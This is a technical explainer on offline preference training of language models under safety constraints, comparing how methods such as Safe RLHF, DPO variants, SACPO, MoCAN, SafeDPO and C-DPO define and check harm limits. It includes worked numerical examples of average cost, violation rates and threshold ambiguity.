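# Checking whether language models trained offline on preference data meet their safety constraints

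## What does it mean for a language model to satisfy a safety constraint?

A large language model writes text in reply to a prompt, and developers usually train it in stages. The model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing, then to imitate good answers to instructions, and then to favour the kind of answer that people prefer when they compare two. In this last stage, called preference training, being helpful conflicts with avoiding harm, because the answer that best helps a user with a dangerous request is often the most harmful one. One way to handle this conflict, taken from constrained reinforcement learning, is to make the model as helpful as possible while keeping harm within a limit, called the safety constraint.

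Much of this work trains models offline, using only a fixed set of responses that people have already compared and labelled. Nobody scores new responses from the model as it changes, so whether the finished model stays within the safety limit is a separate question. That question has no definite answer until someone defines "within the limit", because papers in the field use the word "constraint" for at least four different requirements, and a model can meet one while badly failing another.

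### Policies and labelled comparisons

Researchers call a language model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over responses. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a response, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model answers $x$ with $y$. The model builds its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so this probability is a product:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

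A language model can respond harmlessly to a prompt on one occasion and harmfully to the same prompt on the next. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) brought constrained reinforcement learning to language models in *Safe RLHF*, and chose the small open model Alpaca-7B as their starting point partly because it behaves this way. A constraint on a policy applies to its whole distribution of responses, so one harmless response is little evidence that the model satisfies it.

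Preference training starts from a reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This policy usually comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

Each preference pair in the training data consists of two responses to one prompt and a judgement about which is better. In the data collected by Dai and colleagues, annotators first mark each response as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then rank the pair separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. For the question "How to become a serial killer", one response gives a full, well-organised answer, while the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. The full answer ranks higher for helpfulness and the refusal for harmlessness. An annotator who could give only one overall verdict would have to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, and the data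 would not show how they did so. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes a related dataset, gives an empirical reason to keep the labels separate, since it found no significant correlation between its helpfulness score and the safety label.

Most studies of offline safety training use the same public dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has about 27,000 training entries and 3,000 test entries. Each entry has a prompt, two responses, a label for the more helpful response, a label for the safer one, and a flag marking each response as safe or unsafe. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues) describes the larger family the dataset belongs to, which has 44,600 prompts, 265,000 question-answer pairs, 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. The binary flag doesn't record severity, so a method that relies only on the flag treats minor and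 severe harms the same.

### From comparisons to scores

To learn from comparisons, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every response a hidden score $r(x,y)$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The larger the gap between two responses' scores, the more often people prefer the higher-scoring one. A gap of zero means an even split, and a gap of 2 means that people prefer the higher-scoring response about 88% of the time.

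The predicted preference between two responses depends only on the difference between their scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the scores therefore leaves every predicted preference unchanged. This is harmless for helpfulness, because the best policy also stays the same. It matters for a limit on harm, because comparisons can establish that one set of bomb-making instructions is more harmful than another, but not whether either is above or below a threshold.

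The safe-or-unsafe flags fill this gap. Dai and colleagues train a cost model, a network that estimates a cost $c(x,y)$, where higher means more harmful. They imagine a response that sits exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, and they give it a cost of zero. A response with the harmful label should then "win" a comparison of harmfulness against this imaginary one, and a harmless response should lose. The training loss has a part for the comparisons and a part for the flags:

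$$\mathcal{L}_c = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(c(x,y_w) - c(x,y_l))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(s_w\,c(x,y_w)) + \log\sigma(s_l\,c(x,y_l))\big].$$

Here $y_w$ is the more harmful response of the pair, and $s$ is $+1$ for a harmful response and $-1$ for a harmless one. Because of these flags, a positive cost means that the cost model classifies the response as harmful, which is why so many papers set their threshold at zero.

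The size of a cost is harder to interpret. Under the part of the loss that uses the flags, a cost of −5 corresponds to a 99.3% probability that the response is harmless, and a cost of −10 to 99.995%. Lowering a response's cost from −5 to −10 therefore barely changes this probability, but it lowers an average cost as much as moving a response from +5 to 0, the border between harmful and harmless.

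### The KL penalty and direct preference optimization

A policy that chases a learned score without restraint tends to drift into text on which the score is unreliable. The usual objective therefore includes a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

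The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution is from the reference policy's, and a larger $\beta$ keeps them closer. $D$ is the distribution of prompts.

Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) pursues this objective by generating responses, scoring them and adjusting the model, again and again. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, avoids the loop. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution of the penalised problem,

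$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. They solve this for the score, which gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$, and put the result into the Bradley–Terry formula. $Z(x)$ is far too expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy and its reference. Write $\rho(y) = \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for how many times likelier the policy makes a response than the reference policy does. The loss is then

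$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)\right].$$

Here $y_w$ is the response that annotators preferred. The loss falls when the policy raises the probability of $y_w$, relative to the reference policy, by more than it raises that of the rejected response $y_l$. The loss has no term for harm, so if annotators preferred a harmful answer because it was helpful, DPO on those labels makes that answer more likely.

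### The constrained problem

The safety constraint enters as a condition on the same objective:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\,y\sim\pi}\big[c(x,y)\big] \le d.$$

The policy should be as helpful as possible while staying close to its reference and keeping its average cost at or below a threshold $d$. The average is over responses that the policy itself produces, which may differ from those in the dataset.

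Most methods turn the constrained problem into an unconstrained one by replacing the reward $r$ with $r - \lambda c$. The multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how heavily cost counts against helpfulness, and for the right $\lambda$ the two problems have the same solution, provided that some policy stays strictly below the cost limit. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) observe in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* that such a policy is easy to find if usefulness does not matter, because the model can decline anything potentially unsafe. It is harder to meet the limit with a model that people would still want to use.

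### Four requirements under one name

**Average cost.** The condition above, an expected-cost constraint, is the most common version. The field began with Dai and colleagues' limit on every response that the policy can produce. They replaced it with a limit on the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every possible response is safe. They also added an adjustable offset to control the probability of harmful output, although the offset directly changes the average rather than that probability. Wachi and colleagues' SACPO, which trains for helpfulness and safety in successive steps, keeps the average form. So does C-DPO, which Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) present in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*.

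**Improvement by a margin.** Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, require the policy to beat its reference by a set amount $b$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[c] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c] \ge b.$$

MoCAN uses trained reward and safety models, while the related method PECAN uses only preference data. The margin is equivalent to an average-cost limit set at the reference policy's average minus $b$. A shift in cost that depends only on the prompt adds the same amount to both policies' averages and cancels, so the margin is meaningful even when comparisons don't determine the zero point of the cost scale. But the margin doesn't set an absolute standard. If the reference policy's average cost is +6 and the margin is 4, a policy that averages +2 passes.

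*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) also compares the policy with its reference, but over the whole distribution of costs. The ideal is stochastic dominance, where the policy is no more likely than its reference to exceed any given cost. The condition used in training is looser. It adds up the improvements at the points of the distribution where the policy does better and requires the total to reach a minimum. A policy could meet this condition by improving a lot on mild responses while its worst responses got worse.

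**A limit on the violation rate.** The violation rate is the share of responses that an evaluator classes as harmful, and this requirement caps it:

$$P_{x\sim D,\,y\sim\pi}\big(c(x,y) > 0\big) \le \alpha.$$

In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) develop a constraint of this form for fine-tuning in general, with $\alpha$ set to 5% in their main experiments, but they count a different event. They take a stored set of safe responses and count a violation when fine-tuning has lowered a response's log-probability by more than 0.1, a drop of roughly 10% in its probability. The constraint limits the share of stored examples on which the model has regressed, but does not directly limit the share of the model's own responses that are harmful. A reference model that was unsafe to begin with could satisfy it.

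**No harmful response at all.** The strictest version is the one that Safe RLHF set aside:

$$c(x,y) \le 0 \quad\text{for every prompt } x \text{ and every response } y \text{ that } \pi \text{ can produce.}$$

SafeDPO (Kim and colleagues) treats the reward of an unsafe response as minus infinity, so the ideal policy gives every such response a probability of zero. This assumes that, for every prompt, the reference policy gives safe responses at least some minimum share of its probability. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same requirement but replaces minus infinity with a finite penalty $C$, so the probability of an unsafe response approaches zero only as $C$ grows without bound. Other things being equal, the penalty shrinks the odds of an unsafe response against a safe one by a factor of $e^{C/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 when $C/\beta$ is 10.

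These results describe the ideal solution of an optimisation problem whose constraint allows no harmful responses. An ordinary language model gives every possible next token a probability above zero, so a trained network can approach this limit but not reach it, unless the sampling procedure cuts off unlikely tokens. In their experiments, Kim and colleagues therefore measure a "harmless ratio", the share of responses with a cost of zero or less, which equals one minus the violation rate.

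### How an average can pass while responses fail

Suppose a policy produces 100 responses. Ninety have a cost of −5 and ten have a cost of +20. The average is

$$\frac{90\times(-5) + 10\times 20}{100} = -2.5,$$

so the policy meets an average-cost limit of zero with some room, and one response in ten is harmful. If further training pushed the ninety safe responses down to −10, the average would fall to −7 and the ten harmful ones would still be there. The table applies each requirement to the original 100 responses, on the assumption that the reference policy averages +3.

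| Requirement | Limit chosen | Value | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | at most 0 | −2.5 | Yes |
| Improvement over the reference policy | at least 5 | 5.5 | Yes |
| Violation rate | at most 5% | 10% | No |
| No harmful response | none | 10 responses | No |

A model can also fail the average-cost limit when its violation rate is low. With 97 responses at −0.5 and three at +20, the violation rate is only 3%, but the average is slightly above zero, so the model fails. The violation rate counts marginal and catastrophic failures the same, so it is not simply a better measure than the average. Someone who cares about rare, severe harm might think this model should fail.

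Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the offsetting of unsafe responses by safe ones "safety compensation". They distinguish an "expected safe" model, which keeps its average cost at or below a threshold of zero, from a "critically safe" one, which produces no response with a positive cost. One of the models they started from had an average cost below the threshold, but nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Liu and colleagues report costs that suggest the same pattern. One C-DPO model averaged −0.58 with a spread of ±16.70, and if those costs followed a bell curve, a little under half of them would be positive.

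A bound on the average also limits the violation rate for quantities that cannot fall below zero. Entesari and Fazlyab show that an average of at most $\mu$ is compatible with a share $\alpha$ of cases above a level $\tau$ exactly when $\alpha\tau < \mu$. For instance, an average of 1 allows 9% of cases to be above 10, but not 11%. Costs in the style of Safe RLHF can be negative, so a bound on their average gives no such limit. For example, ninety-nine responses with a cost of +1 and one with a cost of −99 average exactly zero.

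Peng and colleagues average $\max(c, 0)$ instead of $c$, so that safe responses can't offset harmful ones. Every safe response then counts as zero, however safe it is, and the 100 responses in the table score +2. This average reaches zero only when no harmful responses remain, so a training method can aim for the per-response limit using an ordinary expectation.

The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of requirement, because the averages and the violation rate are all taken over $D$. Suppose we add another 100 responses to the 100 in the table. The new ones answer requests for recipes and travel tips, and each has a cost of −5. The average cost drops to −3.75 and the violation rate to 5%, so the policy now passes the violation-rate limit that it failed before, although it answers dangerous requests the same way.

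## Why does offline training not show whether the constraint is met?

The average cost in the safety constraint is taken over responses that the finished policy would produce. Estimating it requires generating responses from that policy and scoring them. Online training does both at every step because it learns from the scores, but offline training can finish without doing either.

### How an online loop measures cost

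Safe RLHF, the method of Dai and colleagues, is the usual example of an online loop. Each step of training goes as follows:

1. The current policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, two per prompt in the published settings.
2. A reward model scores each response for helpfulness, and the cost model scores it for harm.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost.
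4. The multiplier $\lambda$ goes up if the average cost is above the threshold and down if it is below.

The rule for the last step is

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,\hat J_C,$$

where $\hat J_C$ is the estimated average cost minus the threshold and $\alpha$ is a step size. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.04$, an average cost 5 above the threshold raises $\lambda$ to about 1.22, and an average 5 below lowers it to about 0.82. The estimate is a moving average of the cost model's recent scores, so the developers finish training with a running figure for the quantity that the constraint limits.

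That figure covers only training prompts, includes responses from slightly older versions of the policy, and is only as accurate as the cost model. But if the policy starts to produce a kind of harmful response that was absent from the preference data, and the cost model scores it as harmful, the average rises and training responds. Dai and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure three times. Each time, people labelled new responses from the latest model, so the human labels also reflected changes in the policy.

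Safe RLHF compared adjusting $\lambda$ during training with using seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low weights improved one objective at the expense of the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjusted $\lambda$ when GPT-4 compared the responses. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the best $\lambda$ would give the same solution, so part of the gap may come from the coarse grid. However, nobody knows the best $\lambda$ in advance.

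### What a DPO-style loss depends on

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes DPO as turning alignment into a supervised learning problem. Training generates no new text, and the loss depends only on the ratio $\rho(y_w)/\rho(y_l)$ for responses already in the dataset.

Two policies can therefore have the same loss and very different average costs. Suppose the dataset has one pair for some prompt, a safe response and a harmful one, and the safe response is the preferred one. The table gives invented probabilities for these two responses and for everything else the model might write. (Real responses have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter.)

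| | Reference policy | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored safe response | 10% | 18% | 9% |
| Stored harmful response | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| All other safe responses | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| All other harmful responses | 40% | 20% | 70% |
| **Total harmful** | **50%** | **22%** | **71%** |

Both trained policies make the stored safe response nine times as likely as the stored harmful one, so with $\beta = 0.1$ they have the same DPO loss, 0.589. But policy A is much safer than the reference policy, and policy B is much more harmful.

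More data would narrow this gap. If the pairs covered every response the model might give, the policy with the lowest loss would be unique, and its average cost would follow from the costs of the responses. Proofs that DPO-style training solves the constrained problem rely on a similar assumption. For example, Liu and colleagues assume a "sufficiently large" dataset that fits the preference model perfectly. But a dataset of 27,000 pairs covers only a tiny share of the possible responses.

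### Where offline methods get their safety pressure

An offline method needs some other way to decide how strongly to favour safety. The table compares the methods from the previous section with PD-DPO, from *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025). "Primal-dual" means training alternates between updating the policy and updating $\lambda$.

| Method | What sets the pressure towards safety | Does training score the changing policy's own responses? |
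|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Updates to λ | Yes, at every step |
| SACPO | A value of λ chosen by hand | No |
| P-SACPO | A mixing ratio chosen by hand | No |
| MoCAN and PECAN | A value of λ computed from the reference policy's responses | No |
| SafeDPO and BSO | Reordered pairs and a fixed penalty | No |
| C-DPO | Updates to λ | Yes, after each round |
| PD-DPO, fixed version | A value of λ chosen by hand | No |
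| PD-DPO, adaptive version | Updates to λ | Yes, before each update to λ |

**SACPO** trains for helpfulness first and safety second. This works in theory because the ideal solution of the penalised problem splits into factors:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \underbrace{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}_{\text{policy trained for helpfulness}} \times\; e^{-\lambda c(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The second stage can therefore start from the helpful policy, use it as the new reference, and run DPO on safety comparisons with $\beta/\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. The resulting policy solves the constrained problem only if $\lambda$ has the right value.

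Wachi and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by trial. When they train for helpfulness first, they fix $\beta$ at 0.1 and try a wide range of values for $\beta/\lambda$, such as 0.01, which corresponds to $\lambda = 10$. They considered updating $\lambda$ during training but decided against it because evaluations of a language model are noisy and each update would require another round of policy training. The cost threshold isn't an input to their algorithm, so a developer who tightened it from 0 to −3 would get the same model unless they also picked a new $\lambda$.

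The variant P-SACPO avoids some of the retraining by averaging the weights (the numbers inside the network) of the helpful policy and a second policy trained with a deliberately large $\lambda$. Wachi and colleagues tried giving the safer policy shares of 25%, 50% and 75%. They assume that the best $\lambda$ lies between zero and the large value, and that a suitable mixture approximates the policy that this $\lambda$ would produce. The mixing ratio still has no fixed relation to average cost, so a developer would have to measure each mixture to find out which ones meet a given limit.

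Their experiments also give a reason to measure whether the constraint is met rather than rely on $\lambda$. The order of the two stages makes no difference in theory, but the two orders gave only broadly comparable models, with noticeable gaps at some settings that the researchers could not definitively explain. Using KTO instead of DPO as the loss for the safety stage gave much worse results, although the theory allows either. SACPO does let a developer evaluate the model after each stage, which Wachi and colleagues count as an advantage. Their theoretical limit on violations also assumes that the model has already met the constraint when evaluated with the estimated safety function.

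**MoCAN** replaces trial and error with a calculation. Huang and colleagues show that the best $\lambda$ minimises a function that involves only the reference policy. Written with costs and an average-cost limit $d$, it is

$$g(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{\,(r(x,y)-\lambda(c(x,y)-d))/\beta}\right]\right].$$

The slope of this function is $d$ minus the average cost of $\pi_\lambda$, the ideal policy for that $\lambda$. The function is therefore lowest where the ideal policy's average cost equals the limit $d$, unless the limit is so loose that the ideal policy for $\lambda = 0$ already meets it.

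A small example shows how this works without any response from the trained policy. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often to a single prompt. The harmful response has a reward of 2 and a cost of +4, and the other has a reward of 0 and a cost of −4. Take $\beta = 1$ and a limit of −2 on the average cost. To average −2, the policy must give the harmful response 25% of the time, or at odds of 1 to 3. The ideal policy's odds are $e^{2-8\lambda}$, so $\lambda$ must be about 0.39.

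With a real language model, Huang and colleagues estimated the function by sampling 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from the reference policy and scoring them with trained reward and cost models. They used the resulting $\lambda$ to relabel pairs, then trained a model once with a DPO-style loss. This $\lambda$ is right for the ideal policy, but the trained network only approximates that policy, and the procedure doesn't measure how closely. Huang and colleagues compared predicted and measured costs afterwards, in a separate experiment.

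**SafeDPO and BSO** use the safe-or-unsafe flags instead of a cost model or a multiplier. Both start from pairs ranked by helpfulness and change them in two ways, as Nguyen and colleagues describe. If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap the ranking. If both responses are unsafe, they drop the pair. The loss then includes a penalty $C$. In SafeDPO, a pair with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one contributes

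$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)} - C\right).$$

With a larger $C$, the policy must favour the safe response by more before the loss becomes small. A pair of safe responses has no penalty and is treated as in ordinary DPO.

BSO is a family of losses that includes SafeDPO as a special case. The losses differ in how much weight they give to pairs where the policy doesn't yet favour the safe response enough. SafeDPO caps this weight at a fixed value, however large $C$ is. Nguyen and colleagues prefer a version in which the weight keeps growing.

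Strict safety would need an unlimited $C$, but a very large $C$ makes some gradients explode and others vanish. A very large penalty would outweigh any difference in helpfulness and reverse the ranking of the pairs, so Nguyen and colleagues swap the pairs in the data and train with a moderate $C$. This reproduces the ranking that strict safety would imply, but the trained policy can still give unsafe responses some probability.

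They drop the doubly unsafe pairs because a perfectly safe policy would give both responses almost no probability, so how the two are ranked doesn't matter. But if every stored response to a prompt is unsafe, the prompt disappears from training, and the trained model's behaviour on it depends entirely on what it learned from other prompts. These may well be the prompts that most reliably draw out harmful answers. Neither method estimates how often the trained policy gives harmful answers.

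### Methods that do sample the policy

C-DPO is a partial exception. It trains in rounds, and Liu and colleagues run each one as follows:

1. They relabel 15,000 stored pairs, preferring whichever response has the higher reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost.
2. They train a policy on the relabelled pairs with DPO.
3. They draw 1,000 prompts at random from the training data, generate four responses to each from the new policy, and score them with a cost model.
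4. They change $\lambda$ by 0.04 times the difference between the average cost and the limit, and start again.

For example, if $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the average cost is 5 above the limit, the next round uses 0.7. In the experiment, $\lambda$ settled near 0.4. The final policy is the one with the highest reward among those whose estimated cost was within the limit.

This measures the policy's own responses, but training uses only their average cost and still learns from the stored responses. If the policy develops a new kind of harmful answer, the average cost rises, and $\lambda$ rises with it. The next round then lowers the probability of the harmful responses in the dataset more strongly, but those may not resemble the new one. Safe RLHF, by contrast, lowers the probability of the new response itself.

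The estimate is also noisy. The costs of one C-DPO model's responses to test prompts had a standard deviation of 16.7. With that spread, an average over 4,000 responses has a standard error of about 0.26 if the responses are independent, and up to 0.53 if the four answers to each prompt have the same cost. That model's average cost was only −0.58, so an error of this size matters when deciding whether a policy's average cost is above or below zero. Choosing among policies from many rounds adds to the problem, because it can favour one whose estimated cost was low by chance.

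Liu and colleagues also simplified the relabelling. The theory requires random labels, with the higher-scoring response winning at the rate the Bradley–Terry model predicts, but they always let the higher-scoring response win. With random labels the loss is lowest at some finite gap between the two responses, whereas with fixed labels it keeps falling as the gap widens. *Suan* (2026) describes IPO, a variant of DPO that limits this widening. Because C-DPO uses fixed labels, even a perfectly optimised policy would differ from the ideal one for the chosen $\lambda$, which makes the sampling step more important. Another flaw, which Huang and colleagues point out, is that the update doesn't stop $\lambda$ from becoming negative, which would reward harm.

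In its theoretical form, PD-DPO also estimates the cost of every intermediate policy, but from human labels instead of a cost model. Du and colleagues suppose that several people label each sampled response as safe or unsafe. If a response has cost $c$, each person calls it unsafe with probability $\sigma(c)$, so the share of "unsafe" labels can be converted back into a cost. If nine out of ten people call a response unsafe, its estimated cost is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. PD-DPO averages these estimates over the sampled responses to estimate the policy's cost, then uses the result to update $\lambda$.

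This would be expensive. A response with a cost of −5 gets an "unsafe" label about once in 150 times, so a small panel would almost always agree that it is safe. The conversion formula then gives a cost of minus infinity, unless someone sets a lower limit. The theoretical guarantee applies to a policy picked at random from all the rounds, so it doesn't rule out violations by individual policies.

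Du and colleagues did not collect these labels in their experiments. Most of their models use a fixed $\lambda$ of 1, 2, 3 or 4 and do not estimate cost during training. They criticise SACPO for needing to know the best $\lambda$ beforehand, but their own fixed versions have the same limitation. The adaptive version, PD-DPO-adaLag, starts from the model trained with $\lambda = 2$ and scores the current policy with a separate cost model released by the Safe RLHF team. The basic method does not need such a model. PD-DPO-adaLag needed less than an hour of extra training and performed better than its starting model.

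### Why comparisons cannot locate the threshold

Even if developers generate responses from the finished policy, they still need a cost function with a meaningful zero, which comparisons alone can't provide.

Take any cost function $c(x,y)$ and add an amount $f(x)$ that depends only on the prompt:

$$c'(x,y) = c(x,y) + f(x).$$

The added amount cancels when people compare two responses to the same prompt, as the previous section explained, so no number of comparisons can tell the two functions apart. Their averages do differ:

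$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\,y\sim\pi}[c'(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\,y\sim\pi}[c(x,y)] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[f(x)].$$

The following example has two equally common prompts and two possible responses to each. The second cost function adds 5 to every cost for prompt 1 and adds 2 to every cost for prompt 2.

| Prompt and response | Policy's probability | First cost function | Second cost function |
|---|---|---|---|
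| Prompt 1, safer response | 80% | −4 | +1 |
| Prompt 1, more harmful response | 20% | +1 | +6 |
| Prompt 2, safer response | 60% | −3 | −1 |
| Prompt 2, more harmful response | 40% | +2 | +4 |
| **Average cost** | | **−2.0** | **+1.5** |
| **Violation rate** | | **30%** | **70%** |

Under both cost functions, the two responses to each prompt differ in cost by 5, so both functions predict that people will judge the higher-cost response more harmful 99.3% of the time. But if the average cost must not exceed zero, the policy meets the constraint under the first function and violates it under the second.

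Training doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because both cost functions lead to the same policy at the same $\lambda$. For a given $\lambda$, the ideal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}$. Adding $f(x)$ to the cost multiplies this expression by the same factor for every response to a prompt, and the factor cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. However, the two cost functions need different values of $\lambda$ to meet the limit, and the comparisons contain no information about which value is needed. This applies to SACPO when its safety stage uses DPO, because that stage learns only from comparisons.

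Asking people to compare responses to different prompts would help only partly. It could determine the costs of responses to one prompt relative to those for another, but adding the same constant to every cost would leave all the comparisons unchanged.

### What labels and margins can fix

One solution is to collect absolute labels. If the probability of an "unsafe" label is $\sigma(c)$, the safer response to prompt 1 would be labeled unsafe about 2% of the time under the first cost function in the table and about 73% of the time under the second. Enough labels would show which function is right. Dai and colleagues need the zero point to adjust $\lambda$. They note that without the labels they could not update $\lambda$, and their method would reduce to training with a fixed weight.

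Labels cost money, and the zero point is only as reliable as the human judgements behind it. Pairs of annotators in that project agreed on safety 66.5% of the time. The cost model classified 95.6% of test responses correctly in the first round of training but only about 85% in the second and third. If the cost model places zero 2 points too high, every cost comes out 2 points too low, and averaging over more responses from the policy doesn't correct the error.

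Absolute labels also don't remove the need to sample the policy. SafeDPO and BSO use a safe-or-unsafe label for every stored response, so locating the threshold isn't a problem for them. But the labels cover only those responses, and the policy will mostly generate others.

The other solution is to use the margin over the reference policy, as Huang and colleagues do, because $f(x)$ cancels there too. Suppose the reference policy in the example gives each response half the time. Its average cost is then −1.0 under the first function and +2.5 under the second, and the trained policy improves on it by exactly 1.0 under both. But to convert a margin into an absolute limit, a developer needs the reference policy's average cost on a scale with a meaningful zero, which again requires labels.

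PECAN uses margins to avoid training a cost model. It first trains two models with DPO, one on the helpfulness comparisons and one, $\pi_s$, on the safety comparisons. The relation behind DPO then gives an implied cost:

$$c(x,y) = -\beta\log\frac{\pi_s(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \beta\log Z_s(x).$$

The last term is unknown, but it depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't affect a margin. PECAN generates responses from the reference policy, records their probabilities under all three models, and computes $\lambda$ as MoCAN does. It then relabels the stored pairs and trains the final policy.

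Huang and colleagues test whether MoCAN's models satisfy their constraints, but they exclude PECAN from that test because it doesn't use reward and safety models. They evaluate PECAN only by asking GPT-4 Turbo to compare its responses with those of the reference policy. The resulting win rate can't show whether the margin was met, because it measures how often one response is better, not how much the average cost fell. A developer could score PECAN's responses with a separate cost model, but the margin uses the scale of the implied cost, and the two scales agree only if $\pi_s$ and the cost model have both learned the same underlying cost. The developer could also score new responses with the implied cost itself, but any error in $\pi_s$ would then affect both the choice of $\lambda$ and the check.

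## Can the policy's cost be predicted from the training data?

The ideal policy for a given $\lambda$ has a known formula that contains only the reference policy and the reward and cost scores, so a developer can in principle use it to estimate the average cost before training. Huang and colleagues tried this with a 7-billion-parameter model, and the predictions came close to the measured values. Several papers also prove limits on how far a policy trained on preference data can exceed its cost threshold. These limits are too loose to be informative about a real language model, but they show what makes a violation more likely.

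### Reweighting the reference policy's responses

Write $s = r - \lambda c$ for the combined score. The ideal policy, which is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{s/\beta}$, gives the same responses as the reference policy, but in different proportions. A developer can therefore sample $n$ responses to a prompt from the reference policy, score them, and average their costs with weights that imitate the new proportions:

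$$w_i = \frac{e^{\,s_i/\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\,s_j/\beta}}, \qquad \text{predicted cost} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,c_i.$$

The formula for the weights is called a softmax. Averaging the result over many prompts gives a prediction for the whole policy. Huang and colleagues use this estimate to find $\lambda$. They note that the estimate is biased, because it is a nonlinear function of the sample, but that it stabilizes quickly once $n$ is large enough.

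The table works through an invented case with four sampled responses and $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Sampled response | Reward | Cost | Combined score | Weight if β = 1 | Weight if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +4 | 1 | 7% | under 0.01% |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 20% | under 0.01% |
| C | 1 | −2 | 2 | 20% | under 0.01% |
| D | 0 | −6 | 3 | 53% | 99.99% |
| **Predicted cost** | | | | **−3.3** | **−6.0** |
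| **Effective sample size** | | | | **2.7** | **1.0** |

The unweighted average cost is −1.0. With $\beta = 1$ the prediction falls to −3.3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it falls to −6.0, which is the cost of response D.

The last row is a standard measure of how many responses the prediction really rests on:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals $n$ when all the weights are the same and 1 when a single response has all the weight. A low value is a warning that the prediction may be unreliable, but the prediction can also be wrong when the value is high, because the weights don't show whether the most important response is missing from the sample. Suppose the reference policy had not produced D. With $\beta = 0.1$, responses B and C would then share the weight equally. The effective sample size would rise from 1 to 2, and the prediction would be −1.0 instead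 of −6.0.

### Why the sample runs out

The KL divergence sets a rough limit on how far this method can reach. A set of weights on $n$ sampled responses is itself a small probability distribution, and its KL divergence from equal weights is

$$\sum_i w_i \ln(n\,w_i) \;\le\; \ln n.$$

The two sides are equal when one response has all the weight. For 128 responses the limit is $\ln 128 \approx 4.85$, so no weighting of them can represent a policy with a larger divergence from the reference policy on that prompt.

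The KL divergence also indicates how rarely the reference policy would produce the trained policy's typical responses. It is the average of $\ln\rho(y)$ over the trained policy's responses, where $\rho$ is again the ratio of the two policies' probabilities. If the divergence is 10, a typical response is about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, times more likely under the trained policy. The reference policy would need to generate roughly 22,000 responses to a prompt before it produced one of this kind.

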